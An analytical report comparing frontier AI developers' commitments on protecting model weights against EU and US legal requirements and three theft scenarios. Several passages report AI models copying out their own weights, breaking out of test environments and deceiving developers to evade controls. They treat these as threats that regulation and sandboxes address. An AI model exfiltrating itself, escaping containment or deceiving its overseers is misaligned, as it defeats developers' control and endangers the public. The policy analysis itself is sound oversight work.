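This list is less informative, though it looks more ambitious because it includes states. xAI used to say that its security was sufficient and now says that it is designed to protect against these attackers, which could be true even if the design often fails. The list also covers almost every attacker. Taken literally, it even includes OC5 operations, which xAI can hardly be promising to stop, since RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024. The documented goal may well be more precise, but xAI doesn't promise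 in the framework to publish it.

xAI now gives better evidence of its security. It says it based its security standards on the third revision of NIST SP 800-171, the US government standard that also appears in RAND's SL3 benchmark, and that SOC 2 Type II evaluations support them. Basing standards on NIST SP 800-171 is weaker than complying with it, but outsiders can look up what it requires, so they can learn more from it than from the three practices, whose wording xAI has not changed.

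Both versions also cover the risk that a rival uses the product to collect large numbers of reasoning traces, the step-by-step text a model writes before it answers, and trains its own model to imitate them. xAI says it has measures against this extraction but doesn't describe them.

xAI doesn't tie any of this to a capability threshold. All of its models appear to get the same protection, and that has an advantage, since the protection doesn't depend on a test that detects a dangerous ability in time. The drawback is that a much more capable Grok wouldn't automatically get stronger security. The current version offers two weaker substitutes: the annual review, and a general promise to continue developing a model only if its overall risks are acceptable.

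### Meta: tighter access at high and critical risk

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated April 7, 2026, is the second version of the company's framework, previously called the Frontier AI Framework. Meta assesses how much a model could contribute to specific catastrophes involving cyberattacks, chemical or biological weapons, or a loss of control over AI. Like Microsoft, it rates the model before adding safeguards and uses that rating to decide how to protect the weights.

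| Rating | Microsoft | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Below high | Baseline protection for every model it screens | Depends on how Meta plans to deploy the model |
| High | Measures that protect against most cybercrime groups and insiders | "Heightened access controls to model weights" and security protections, to prevent tampering or exfiltration |
| Critical | The highest level of safeguards, probably with hardened workstations and physical bandwidth limits | Heightened access controls, overseen by one or two named executives, to prevent tampering or exfiltration "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable" |

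Meta doesn't define "heightened", so access could shrink from a thousand people to ten or only to nine hundred. Meta once promised to limit access to its unreleased weights to people whose jobs required it, but the current framework's table of commitments omits even that loose test. Meta promises a baseline of controls against "internal and external threat actors", which includes every possible attacker, and doesn't say which ones the controls should stop.

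Meta distinguishes between state and non-state actors, and between high-skill and low-skill actors, when it models misuse. It could use the same categories for attackers who might steal the weights.

Meta promises controls and protections to prevent the theft of models rated high, without conditions. For models rated critical, it promises to prevent theft only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. It is strange to add these conditions only for the more dangerous models. The technical condition is harmless, since nobody can do what is technically impossible, and Meta may expect stronger thieves to go after a critical model. The commercial condition is harder to justify, because security that slows down research or delays a product could count as impracticable, and Meta doesn't say how much cost or delay would be too much.

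In another passage, however, Meta explains that a critical model needs such strict limits on access that they are "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because developing a model requires many people to work with it. Meta will therefore continue development only if it has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. This is Meta's strongest statement about access, since it treats the limits as a reason to stop ordinary work. The two passages are compatible if Meta means that it will protect the weights as well as it practicably can and halt development in the meantime, but the strength of that protection would still depend on what Meta finds commercially practicable.

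Meta made the ratings easier to reach in 2026 and their consequences milder, according to its change log. The 2025 version mainly tested whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Now a model usually qualifies if it could "substantially contribute" to one, so more models should come under the tighter controls. Meta also replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" at the critical rating, and "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" at the high rating. The lower threshold improves protection of the weights, but the milder consequences mean that a critical model may remain in active use inside the company, where more people and systems could expose its weights.

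The boundary between the two ratings also depends partly on theft. For chemical and biological risks, Meta defines a critical model in part as one that could meaningfully contribute to an attack even before full deployment, and it lists "weight exfiltration" among the ways this could happen. Taken literally, this definition could make many high-risk models critical, because a thief would get their dangerous abilities without the safeguards that would make them acceptable to release. Meta presumably also considers how likely a theft is. If so, a model's rating, which determines how well Meta protects it, depends partly on how well Meta thinks it is already protected.

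The question has practical importance because Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, 2026, found that Muse Spark likely reached high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. With refusals and monitoring in place, Meta rated the risk moderate or lower and released the model in its Meta AI assistant. The commitment on weights still follows the rating before safeguards, so Muse Spark should have both the heightened access controls and the security protections. Meta's framework also requires such reports to include an overview of weight security, and this report's section on security practices takes up roughly one page out of more than 150.

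### Protecting weights that may later be public

Meta's promise to guard model weights may seem odd, because the company built much of its reputation in AI on models that anyone could download. Muse Spark is proprietary, but Mark Zuckerberg said the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

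Meta has good reasons to protect a model's weights before a release. It evaluates the model first, then decides whether to publish the weights, offer access through its products or keep the model internal. If someone steals and publishes the weights during the evaluation, Meta loses that choice. A thief might also take a version that Meta never intended to release. Meta says it may train "helpful-only" versions, which don't refuse any request, to find out what a model can do at its most dangerous. Those versions need protection even after Meta has published the ordinary model.

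A developer that publishes its weights loses most of the reason to prevent copying, but it still needs to prevent tampering, because an attacker who secretly altered the official file could affect everyone who downloaded it. Meta's controls are meant to prevent both tampering and exfiltration, so some of them should still matter after the weights are released.

Meta says in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) that its standards apply whether a model is open, closed or available through an interface. In practice, an open release should be much harder to approve. For a closed model, Meta considers attackers who use prompts to get past its refusals. For an open model, it also considers attackers who can retrain it, and it estimates the worst case by training the model in the dangerous field. Refusals that lower a closed model's risk from high to moderate would probably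 fail this test. Muse Spark's safeguards may therefore be adequate for an assistant on Meta's servers but far from adequate if users could download the model. If Meta wanted to publish the weights later, its framework would require it to update the report.

This makes weight security an important part of Meta's case for its closed models. When Meta tests the safeguards on a model it doesn't plan to publish, it takes into account that fewer people can reach the model and that security measures prevent unauthorized access. The model's final rating can be low partly because outsiders can't get the weights. But readers can't judge how much security contributes to the rating, since Meta doesn't say how capable an attacker its security would stop.

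Researchers at an open-weight developer are used to sharing models freely, so a dangerous model may already have been copied to many machines by the time an evaluation reveals the danger. Meta responds by monitoring a model's abilities throughout development and running further tests when those abilities grow. It doesn't promise heightened access controls until a model receives a high rating, though applying them earlier would be safer for a model that might receive one.

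### Amazon, G42 and the rest of the survey

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* also ties safeguards to capability. It focuses on severe risks unique to frontier models and sets Critical Capability Thresholds for CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. When tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, the development team "will apply appropriate safeguards", according to METR's excerpt of the framework.

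This commitment has a clear trigger, but the response it requires is very open. "Appropriate" might mean security against a foreign intelligence service or just giving fewer people access.

Amazon describes its security in an appendix titled "Amazon's Foundational Security Practices". Amazon's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, its answers to an international questionnaire on the OECD's website, also refers readers to that appendix. The title suggests company-wide practices more than extra protection for Amazon's most dangerous models. A baseline that doesn't change when a model crosses a threshold can't be the additional safeguard that the threshold calls for, although a strong baseline is still valuable at Amazon, which runs one of the largest cloud businesses and has extensive experience keeping customers' data apart.

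METR counts Amazon among the nine developers that set conditions for halting a release, but not among the eight that set conditions for halting development. This matters for weight security because the weights need protection well before release.

G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, is on both lists. Its thresholds mark the points at which a model "requires substantially enhanced safeguards". METR quotes two initial thresholds, one for biological threats and one for offensive cybersecurity, and each calls for "strict, proactive measures". The biological threshold includes a model that helps someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a weapon.

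These thresholds determine when G42 must strengthen its safeguards. They don't show whether its security rises in numbered steps, as in DeepMind's first framework, or which RAND levels any such steps would match. A numbered scale would still need to be translated into RAND's terms, as DeepMind's first scale and Anthropic's ASLs do.

Among the remaining developers in the survey, the AI coding company Magic describes its capability levels as illustrative and promises to develop detailed tests before it deploys frontier coding models. Cohere's and NVIDIA's frameworks cover weight security, but METR doesn't find capability thresholds in either, so neither sets a capability level at which protection must increase.

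### An attacker without controls, and controls without an attacker

xAI's 2025 framework comes close to a named attacker without controls, since its three practices could hardly support the claim. Meta's is the clearest case of controls without a named attacker. Each kind of promise can mislead, but in different ways.

A developer that names an attacker it says it can stop accepts some responsibility for the result, while one that lists controls accepts responsibility mainly for the effort. If an ordinary criminal group had stolen Grok's weights in early 2026, xAI's claim would have been obviously false. If the same group stole Muse Spark's weights, Meta could say that it had heightened its access controls, as promised, but that they were not enough.

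Before a theft, however, specific controls are easier to check than a claim like xAI's. An outsider could not tell whether xAI's claim was based on months of simulated attacks or on one manager's optimistic judgment. An auditor can check on any given day whether a company encrypts the weights, how many people can reach them, and who approved each person's access. But the controls have to be specific. An auditor could confirm that Meta's access controls had become stricter and still have no standard for deciding whether they were strict enough.

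A threat-actor goal is also useful only if it leaves some attackers out. Microsoft's promise for high-risk models doesn't mention states, so a reader can guess where the protection is likely to fail. xAI's new list includes nearly every possible attacker, so it gives no such indication. In its 2026 text, xAI added a recognized standard and outside evaluations but dropped a falsifiable claim from the 2025 text, which it could have kept alongside them.

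If attackers improved, Microsoft would have to strengthen its controls to keep stopping most cybercrime groups, even if the model's rating didn't change. Meta's promise of heightened access controls would not become harder to keep, and neither would its promise for critical models. The promise for critical models could even become easier to keep if better security became more expensive, because it is qualified by the words "commercially practicable".

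Microsoft's commitment at the high rating is the best of these texts because it names the attackers, gives examples of controls and proposes to test the controls by imitating the attackers. However, it does not state how likely the defenses should be to hold, and "most cybercrime groups" is vague. A developer could fix this without giving a thief much help. For example, it could state that a hired team of ten with three months and no initial access should probably fail to copy the weights, and then report whether such a team had tried.

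## What the EU Code of Practice and US state laws ask for

Microsoft and xAI chose to name the attackers they plan for, and developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise to do the same. The Code is a guide to complying with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models with adequate cybersecurity. US states have relied more on disclosure, mostly requiring developers to publish what they do and letting them decide how strong the protection should be.

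### The Security Goal

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a Safety and Security chapter, which independent experts drafted for models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones on the market. In Commitment 6, signatories promise enough security that the risks from theft, unauthorized access and unauthorized release are acceptable. This commitment starts during development and lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

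Each signatory must define a Security Goal that specifies the threat actors its security is intended to protect against. The goal must include "non-state external threats", insider threats and any other threat actors the developer expects. The glossary describes the external attackers as about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, with major attack infrastructure but no existing access. Apart from the currency, this is almost exactly RAND's description of an outside attacker in class OC3.

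The Code's definition of insiders is broader than RAND's. It covers senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, accidental leaks, and AI models that copy out their own weights.

The Code covers foreign governments only through the words "other expected threat actors". A developer must consider both what its models can do now and what it expects them to do later. A developer that expects a model to automate AI research can hardly claim that no foreign intelligence service will be interested. But the Code has no equivalent of RAND's distinction between a government's standard operations and its top-priority ones, so a developer could name foreign governments in its security goal without indicating how serious an attack it means to withstand.

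The Code also doesn't specify how likely security measures must be to succeed. RAND's SL3 should probably stop the attackers it covers, whereas the Code requires signatories to name the attackers they intend to stop and put in place measures that "meet" that goal. A cautious developer might take that to mean a 95 percent chance of stopping a given operation, while a less cautious one might accept 60 percent.

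A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. The exemption is narrower than Google DeepMind's option of matching its rivals' security, because it applies only if someone has published the weights of a more capable model.

### How SL3 dropped out of the Code

An earlier draft, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), would have committed signatories to meeting "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates the draft to March 11, 2025, four months before the final text. The Swiss legal summary *Take-Aways (AI)*, from datenrecht.ch, lists the concrete security target among that draft's amendments.

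| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | RAND's SL3 goal or equivalent | A Security Goal that includes the named threat actors |
| Outside attackers | "Well-resourced and motivated" adversaries below state level | Non-state attackers, with figures close to RAND's OC3 |
| Insiders | Humans and AI systems | Humans and AI systems, plus accidental leaks |
| Stronger protection | Higher goals, with SL4 and SL5 as examples | Other expected threat actors; no numbered level |
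| What the commitment protects | Unreleased weights and training secrets, such as algorithmic insights and code | Models and their physical infrastructure |
| Role of RAND's report | Source of the minimum | One example of guidance a developer may compare itself with |

The EU Code of Practice no longer names SL3 but keeps most of its substance. A developer whose Security Goal covers attacks by its own staff and by ten professionals with a million euros is defending against the same attackers as SL3. The Code doesn't require the developer to state how likely it is to stop them, or to aim for SL4 as its models improve.

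METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* shows what a framework written under the March draft might have looked like. METR wrote it as a template for a hypothetical developer and warned that it was not METR's ideal framework. The developer promises SL3 before it develops a model that is dangerous in cyberattacks or weapons, and "SL4+" before it develops one that can substantially automate AI research. DeepMind's framework recommends only level 2+ for cyberattacks and weapons. METR also noted that nobody had yet developed SL4+ security measures, which may be one reason a developer would resist promising them.

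The final Code gives no reason for dropping SL3, so the two explanations here are guesses. The first is that a fixed reference to a 2024 report fit poorly with two of the general principles in the third draft. These were that the Code should adapt quickly as technology changes, and that it should recognize other methods that achieve the same safety with less burden. However, the drafters had already adopted these principles when they wrote SL3 into the March text, and the words "or equivalent" already allowed for other methods. The second explanation is that developers objected to SL3 when the drafters invited comments, which were open until March 30.

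### The listed measures and the freedom to replace them

Signatories must also carry out a list of security measures, which the Code sorts into five groups.

| Group | Some of the measures |
|---|---|
| General security | Multifactor authentication; email filters against phishing; rules for removable media; regular software updates |
| Protection of unreleased model parameters | A register of every device and location that stores weights; alerts if someone copies them to an unmanaged device; encryption with at least 256-bit security; restricted access to data centers |
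| Hardened interfaces to unreleased model parameters | Approval of each person and program with access, with checks at least every six months; limits on output rates; fewer people with unrestricted access |
| Insider threats | Background checks; training to recognize insiders; sandboxes around models; checks of training data for tampering |
| Security assurance | Simulated attacks; rewards for outsiders who find flaws; integrity tests of staff; a team that monitors alerts and responds to breaches |

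The register of copies is easy to overlook, but it addresses the problem of forgotten copies, which can undo otherwise strong security.

The Code pairs each measure with an objective, and a developer may substitute another measure that achieves the same objective. For example, a company might forbid certain devices from connecting to the systems that hold weights instead of setting up the alerts for copying that the Code suggests. This gives developers much of the flexibility that OpenAI gets from its unnumbered list of controls, but they must justify each substitution to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models.

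Qualifications weaken some of the Code's strongest measures. Signatories must use, "as appropriate", confidential computing, which protects weights while a model is running and which RAND lists only at SL4. They need outside security reviews only if their own expertise is inadequate, and the company would presumably make that judgment first. The Code also doesn't specify how many independent layers of defense a system needs, whereas RAND does from SL3 up. A developer could therefore implement every measure on the Code's list without meeting RAND's SL3 benchmark.

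The AI Office should learn much more about a developer's security than the public does. Before selling a model, a signatory gives the office a report that states the Security Goal, lists the measures and explains how they meet the goal, including how far they align with relevant guidance. The Code gives RAND's report as an example of such guidance. The public gets at most a summary, with sensitive details removed. A developer may therefore have named attackers to the AI Office even if there are none in its public framework.

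Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days of learning, or having good reason to suspect, that their model was involved. The Code explicitly counts the exfiltration of weights, by a person or by the model itself, as such a breach, even if nobody was hurt.

### Who signed, and what signing means

The Commission's list of signatories to the Code of Practice includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (October 2026). xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter in the summer of 2025. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

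Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers must comply with the AI Act either way. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may show compliance by other means. Meta, which has not signed, therefore has the same duty as signatories to secure a systemic-risk model that it sells in Europe. It would have to make its own case that its protection is adequate, but it would not have to define a Security Goal to do so.

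Following the Code helps a signatory demonstrate compliance, but the Code states that this is not conclusive evidence. The Commission could in principle still find that a signatory had protected its weights inadequately, even if it had defined a Security Goal and carried out the listed measures.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself and require developers to reduce risks. In extreme cases it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* puts the maximum fine for inadequate security at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For the largest developers, the percentage is higher. Models on the market before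 August 2025 have a longer transition period.

The Commission used these powers within weeks. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of binding requests for information from late August 2026. One set covered copyright and training data, and the other covered safety and security, including how developers protect their models from physical, human and AI-related threats. A developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine, and if the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model.

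Press accounts disagree about how many developers had to answer the security questions. Arab 48 reports that the Commission was reviewing more than 30 companies' replies about safety and security. Mondaq says that number refers to the copyright requests and that the Commission has not named the companies that received the security ones. Mondaq's account is more detailed and seems more likely to be right. cash.ch says the Commission requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic.

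etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays a report by the German technology site Heise, links the requests to models that had broken out of their test environments, so the immediate cause was probably not a theft of weights. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before the public learned of them. The questions went beyond these containment failures. cash.ch reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has also warned that terrorists could obtain powerful models, and a theft of weights is one way that could happen.

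By October 11, the Commission had announced no finding that any of these developers had broken the law, and a request for information doesn't imply one. The requests do let the Commission learn details that no public framework contains. It could ask OpenAI which attackers its controls are meant to stop, or ask DeepMind which security level it actually applies to a model. etailment adds that the Commission is building its own secure test environments. Tests there should help it judge what a model can do, but will reveal little about how well the developer guards the weights.

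### What California requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main requirements apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days.

Among other things, the framework must describe the company's cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties. The law doesn't set a minimum strength for those practices. A company may describe them without naming an attacker more specific than "external parties" or tying stronger protection to more capable models. A description as brief as "We encrypt our weights and limit access to them" might be enough.

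Once a company has published a framework, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if the company doesn't follow it or makes materially false or misleading statements about it. This benefits the public because a company can no longer ignore its published promises about weights without risking a penalty. But it also gives companies a reason to be vague, since a company that promises to stop ten professional hackers takes on a legal risk that a company promising "appropriate safeguards" mostly avoids.

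SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

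This condition leaves out most of what a regulator would want to know about. If a foreign intelligence service quietly copied a model's weights and used them for its own research, the theft alone would not be reportable in California, perhaps ever, whereas the EU Code would give the developer five days to report it. Requiring an injury also means the authorities may learn about a theft only after the best time to respond has passed. If a model copied itself out, the incident might be reportable sooner, because SB 53 separately covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

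### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 was more demanding about weights than California's SB 53. It called for protections to reduce the risk of unauthorized access, "including by sophisticated actors", and it treated the theft of weights as a reportable incident if it clearly increased the risk of critical harm, even if no harm had occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53.

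The act's clearest addition is that developers have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline helps only with incidents that developers are required to report. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. A permanent office could build the expertise to ask better questions about security than a general prosecutor would.

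Illinois's SB 315 adds an audit requirement that begins in 2028. California does not require audits, but a company must describe how it uses outside assessors, and one that rarely uses them can say so. An audit could do more for weight security than another disclosure rule, because a company's published list of controls is otherwise unverified. How much more will depend on the commitments being audited. If auditors measure a developer against its own framework, a vague framework will be easy to satisfy.

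### Traces of the laws in the developers' texts

The EU Code's influence is easiest to see in OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*. The four headings of its security table match four of the Code's five groups, in the same order, omitting only general security. OpenAI also lists sandboxes for models under insider threats, which would be unusual in an ordinary security document. The Code treats a model that tries to escape as an insider and puts sandboxes in the same group.

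OpenAI's public text borrows the Code's structure but doesn't contain a Security Goal, which is the most informative part of the Code. Several of the Code's more specific measures, such as the register of every copy of the weights, also have no obvious counterpart in OpenAI's table. The fuller version OpenAI keeps for the EU may well include both the goal and these measures.

The link between DeepMind's framework and the Code is an inference. DeepMind introduced level 2+ in April 2026, nine months after the Code and less than four months before the Commission could enforce the law. The "+" covers insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors", the two groups that every Security Goal must include. DeepMind says its measures are "designed to address" these attackers, which is about as strong as the Code's "intended to protect against". Both texts also give background checks, simulated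 attacks and reviews of training data for tampering as examples. Reviewing training data does little to prevent weight theft, so its appearance in both is fairly good evidence that DeepMind had the Code in mind. But DeepMind could have arrived at the same list independently, since RAND had already identified insiders as a weakness of SL2.

DeepMind may have designed 2+ to satisfy the Code, but it recommends 2+ only for models that reach one of its misuse thresholds. The Code requires a Security Goal covering both groups for every systemic-risk model, except those less capable than an existing open model.

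xAI's debt to the Code is explicit, because its June 2026 framework uses the term "Security Goal". The annual review it promises also matches the Code's requirement to reassess a framework at least every 12 months. xAI's earlier claim about stopping a "motivated non-state actor" dates from two days before SB 53 took effect. xAI may have dropped it because it had become a legal liability, although adopting the Code's language would explain the change equally well.

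Anthropic's published standard is the hardest to reconcile with the Code. The Code defines insider threats as coming from people and models with access to sensitive resources, so every signatory's Security Goal must cover the employees whom ASL-3 excludes. Anthropic's separate compliance documents may cover them. Even if they do, Anthropic's defenses would probably not stop these employees unless it has closed the gap in its insider defenses that it acknowledged in February 2026.

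### Whether a graded scale is mandatory

Neither the EU Code of Practice nor the US state laws require a graded scale of security, though the Code comes closest. For each major risk, signatories must define tiers of model capability, including at least one the model has not yet reached, and describe at a high level the safety and security measures each tier would require. These tiers grade how dangerous a model is rather than how well it is secured. The Code allows a developer to phase in security as its models become more capable, but a developer that applied one sufficiently strong standard from the beginning would not need to add security in stages.

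SB 53 likewise allows several tiers of capability thresholds without requiring them, and it sets no levels for the protection of weights. An audit like the one Illinois requires can test whether a developer keeps its promises, but it doesn't make two developers' promises comparable. DeepMind therefore goes beyond the law's requirements on format by using RAND's levels. A signatory with no numbered level could still owe the AI Office stronger protection than DeepMind's 2+, if its Security Goal covers the same attackers and its measures meet that goal.

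## Three theft scenarios tested against each framework

The laws don't prescribe a format for describing security, so the developers' texts are hard to compare line by line. It is easier to take one theft at a time and ask what each developer has said about it. Suppose a model has just crossed its developer's first threshold for biological or chemical weapons, and three attackers want its weights:

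- a criminal group with ten skilled people, several months and a million dollars
- an employee who has legitimate access to the weights and has taken a bribe to copy them
- a state intelligence service that has made the theft a top priority, as in RAND's class OC5

The thresholds are similar enough for a fair comparison. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all describe a model that gives people with basic scientific training serious help with a known weapon. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refers to people with low to medium resources, and Meta refers to small cells with low or moderate skill. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) does not tie security to capability, so its promises apply to every model.

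Some developers already have to treat their models this way. Anthropic has applied ASL-3 since May 2025 because it could not rule out that a model needed it. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* states that the company could not rule out high chemical and biological risk before it added safeguards.

### The answers in one table

"Promised" means the developer commits to protecting its own models against a group of attackers in which the scenario's attacker would be fairly ordinary. "Recommended only" means the developer thinks models at this threshold should have such protection but does not commit to providing it. "Expressly excluded" means the developer names the attacker as one its security is not meant to stop. "Not stated" covers everything else, including lists of controls that don't specify an attacker.

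| Developer | Well-funded criminal group | Bribed employee with access | Top-priority state operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Recommended only | Recommended only | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Promised | Expressly excluded | Expressly excluded |
| OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Promised | Promised | Not stated |
| xAI | Promised | Promised | Not stated |
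| Meta | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amazon | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

This comparison covers only what developers promise, so a developer with "not stated" in every column may protect its weights better than one with two promises.

No developer clearly says that a model at this threshold should be safe from a top-priority state operation, and only Anthropic says outright that this safety should not be assumed. Anthropic states the limits of its protection more clearly than Meta does. Its two exclusions may look worse than Meta's "not stated", but Meta has not promised to stop the bribed employee either.

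### Cells that could be read differently

Google DeepMind's framework uses the word "recommend" for its security levels, and DeepMind can "otherwise assess" weaker security as adequate. Without that exception, the entries for the criminal group and the employee would be "promised". The entries also depend on which threshold is treated as the first. The comparison uses the Critical Capability Level for weapons. If it used DeepMind's lower, tracked level, all three entries would be "not stated", because that level has no numbered security level.

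DeepMind's recommended level builds on RAND's SL2, which is not meant to stop states, so its entry for the state could arguably be "expressly excluded", though that is an inference. DeepMind mentions state thieves when it explains its recommendation for cyberattacks but not for weapons, so "expressly excluded" would be easier to defend for a model that had crossed only the cyber threshold.

Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its "ASL-3 protections", but it is unclear what that phrase covers, because the current policy does not repeat the list of attackers from version 2.2. If the phrase refers only to the measures, the promise about criminal groups no longer has a clear basis. Anthropic also expects to keep meeting its industry-wide recommendation at this threshold, which covers theft that would help "individual users and relatively small teams". A group of ten might count as a small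 team, but the recommendation is for precautions against "opportunistic theft", and a group that spends months on one target does not fit that description well. The version 2.2 list is therefore still the best support for "promised".

Anthropic's two exclusions come from the same list. Its February 2026 Risk Report supports them, because in it Anthropic acknowledges that it lacked the security to stop such attackers. The employee entry would change to "promised" if the bribed employee had no access to the systems that process weights and no right to request it.

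Microsoft's first two entries depend on how one reads "most" in "most cybercrime groups and insider threats". A strict reader could change the first to "not stated", and the second is also weaker if "most" applies to insiders.

xAI's last entry depends on the phrase "state-sponsored actors". Read literally, the phrase covers a top-priority operation, which would make this entry the only "promised" in its column. But the phrase identifies who is behind an attack, not how much effort they put into it, so xAI could mean the far more common standard operations. xAI's other two entries are also somewhat uncertain, because xAI promises only to maintain a document that names these attackers.

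OpenAI's entry for the bribed employee is hard to decide because its Preparedness Framework mentions "internal" as well as "external" adversaries. Meta uses a similar phrase. But the word "internal" is not enough to count as a promise about this employee, because by the same reading "external" would promise protection against every intelligence service in the world, which neither company can plausibly mean. In its newer framework, OpenAI says its internal monitoring is for "early identification of potential risks", but it could identify a risk early and still fail to stop the employee from copying the weights.

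At the high rating, Meta promises access controls and security protections for the weights "to prevent their tampering or exfiltration". This phrase makes more sense as the purpose of the controls than as a guarantee that no one could steal the weights, so the entries for all three scenarios are "not stated".

Amazon's security measures are "designed to prevent unauthorized access to model weights", according to METR's excerpt of its framework. Amazon may well intend to stop the bribed employee too, but this phrase leaves out the most difficult part of that scenario, which is that the employee misuses authorized access.

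### Raising the capability to automated AI research

Now suppose the model can also do the work of the developer's own AI researchers. The developers set different thresholds for this capability. Anthropic's covers a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost. Google DeepMind's requires roughly comparable cost, and Microsoft's requires a fraction of it. A model that did the work at three times the human cost would cross Anthropic's threshold, but probably not the other two. OpenAI's Critical threshold, as METR quotes it, requires either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

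If the model crosses whatever threshold its developer has set, few of the answers change.

| Developer | What happens to security | Answers that change |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | The recommended level rises from 2+ to 4 | None |
| Anthropic | The industry-wide recommendation extends to top-tier states and insiders with the most access | Employee and state: from "expressly excluded" to "recommended only" |
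| OpenAI | Development halts until OpenAI has specified controls that meet a Critical standard | None |
| Microsoft | The "highest level" of safeguards applies | None |
| xAI | No stated change | None |
| Meta | Depends on whether the model's rating rises to critical | None |
| Amazon | Same general commitment as at its other thresholds | None |

The answers for DeepMind stay the same even though its recommended security rises the most clearly. Level 2+ already covered the criminal group and the employee, though less firmly. Level 4, for which DeepMind's examples include isolating the weights and strengthening data center security, does not cover top-priority state operations. If the state in the scenario had assigned a hundred people for a year, the answer for DeepMind would have changed from "not stated" to "recommended only".

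Anthropic's recommendation explicitly covers theft that would help groups "backed by top-tier states". The change for the bribed employee is a little less certain because Anthropic mainly discusses people who misuse or modify a model inside the company, though it wants developers to restrict even the chief executive and the most privileged engineers. An employee who copies the weights for someone else seems to fall under the broader recommendation on theft. Neither change binds Anthropic in general, but if Anthropic were clearly in the lead, its commitments related to competitors would bring both answers close to "promised".

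OpenAI has committed to a halt, but a thief can still steal a model whose development has stopped, and the copy will be as capable as the model was on the day OpenAI stopped work. The result in all three scenarios depends on how well OpenAI protects the weights during the halt, and it has not published the standard needed to judge this. OpenAI's lower threshold for AI research calls for the same controls as the weapons threshold, so it doesn't change the result.

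For Microsoft, the first two answers remain "promised," assuming the highest level of safeguards should stop at least the attackers named at the level below.

Meta lists automated research as an ability that could contribute to a loss of control, not as a separate threshold. For example, new capabilities might appear faster than the company could evaluate them. A model that can automate research might therefore be rated high or critical, depending on what Meta thinks would follow. At critical, Meta would protect the weights only as far as was "commercially practicable", so that rating makes it no easier to promise that any of the three attackers would fail.

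### What replaces a graded scale

Of the seven developers, only Google DeepMind currently ties rising capability to an ordered set of security levels. Anthropic once did, but it no longer defines levels for future models.

OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta grade how dangerous a model is and change their security requirements at two of those grades, but none of them defines the upper step well. Amazon doesn't say how security should increase from one threshold to another, and xAI has no capability threshold that triggers security requirements.

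Instead of a numbered scale, Microsoft and xAI name attackers, Meta promises tighter access, and OpenAI and Amazon describe controls. Microsoft and xAI answer two of the three scenarios, while the other three developers answer none. A developer can therefore tell readers which thieves it means to stop without using a scale. A scale is more useful for showing what will happen when the model becomes more dangerous.

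A developer can also describe that next step by naming a stronger attacker. The coding company Magic, in a passage that METR quotes, says its controls will make theft extremely difficult for "non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors". This is easy to understand without a number, but Magic gives no date or capability threshold for "eventually", so it could put off protection against state-level actors indefinitely.

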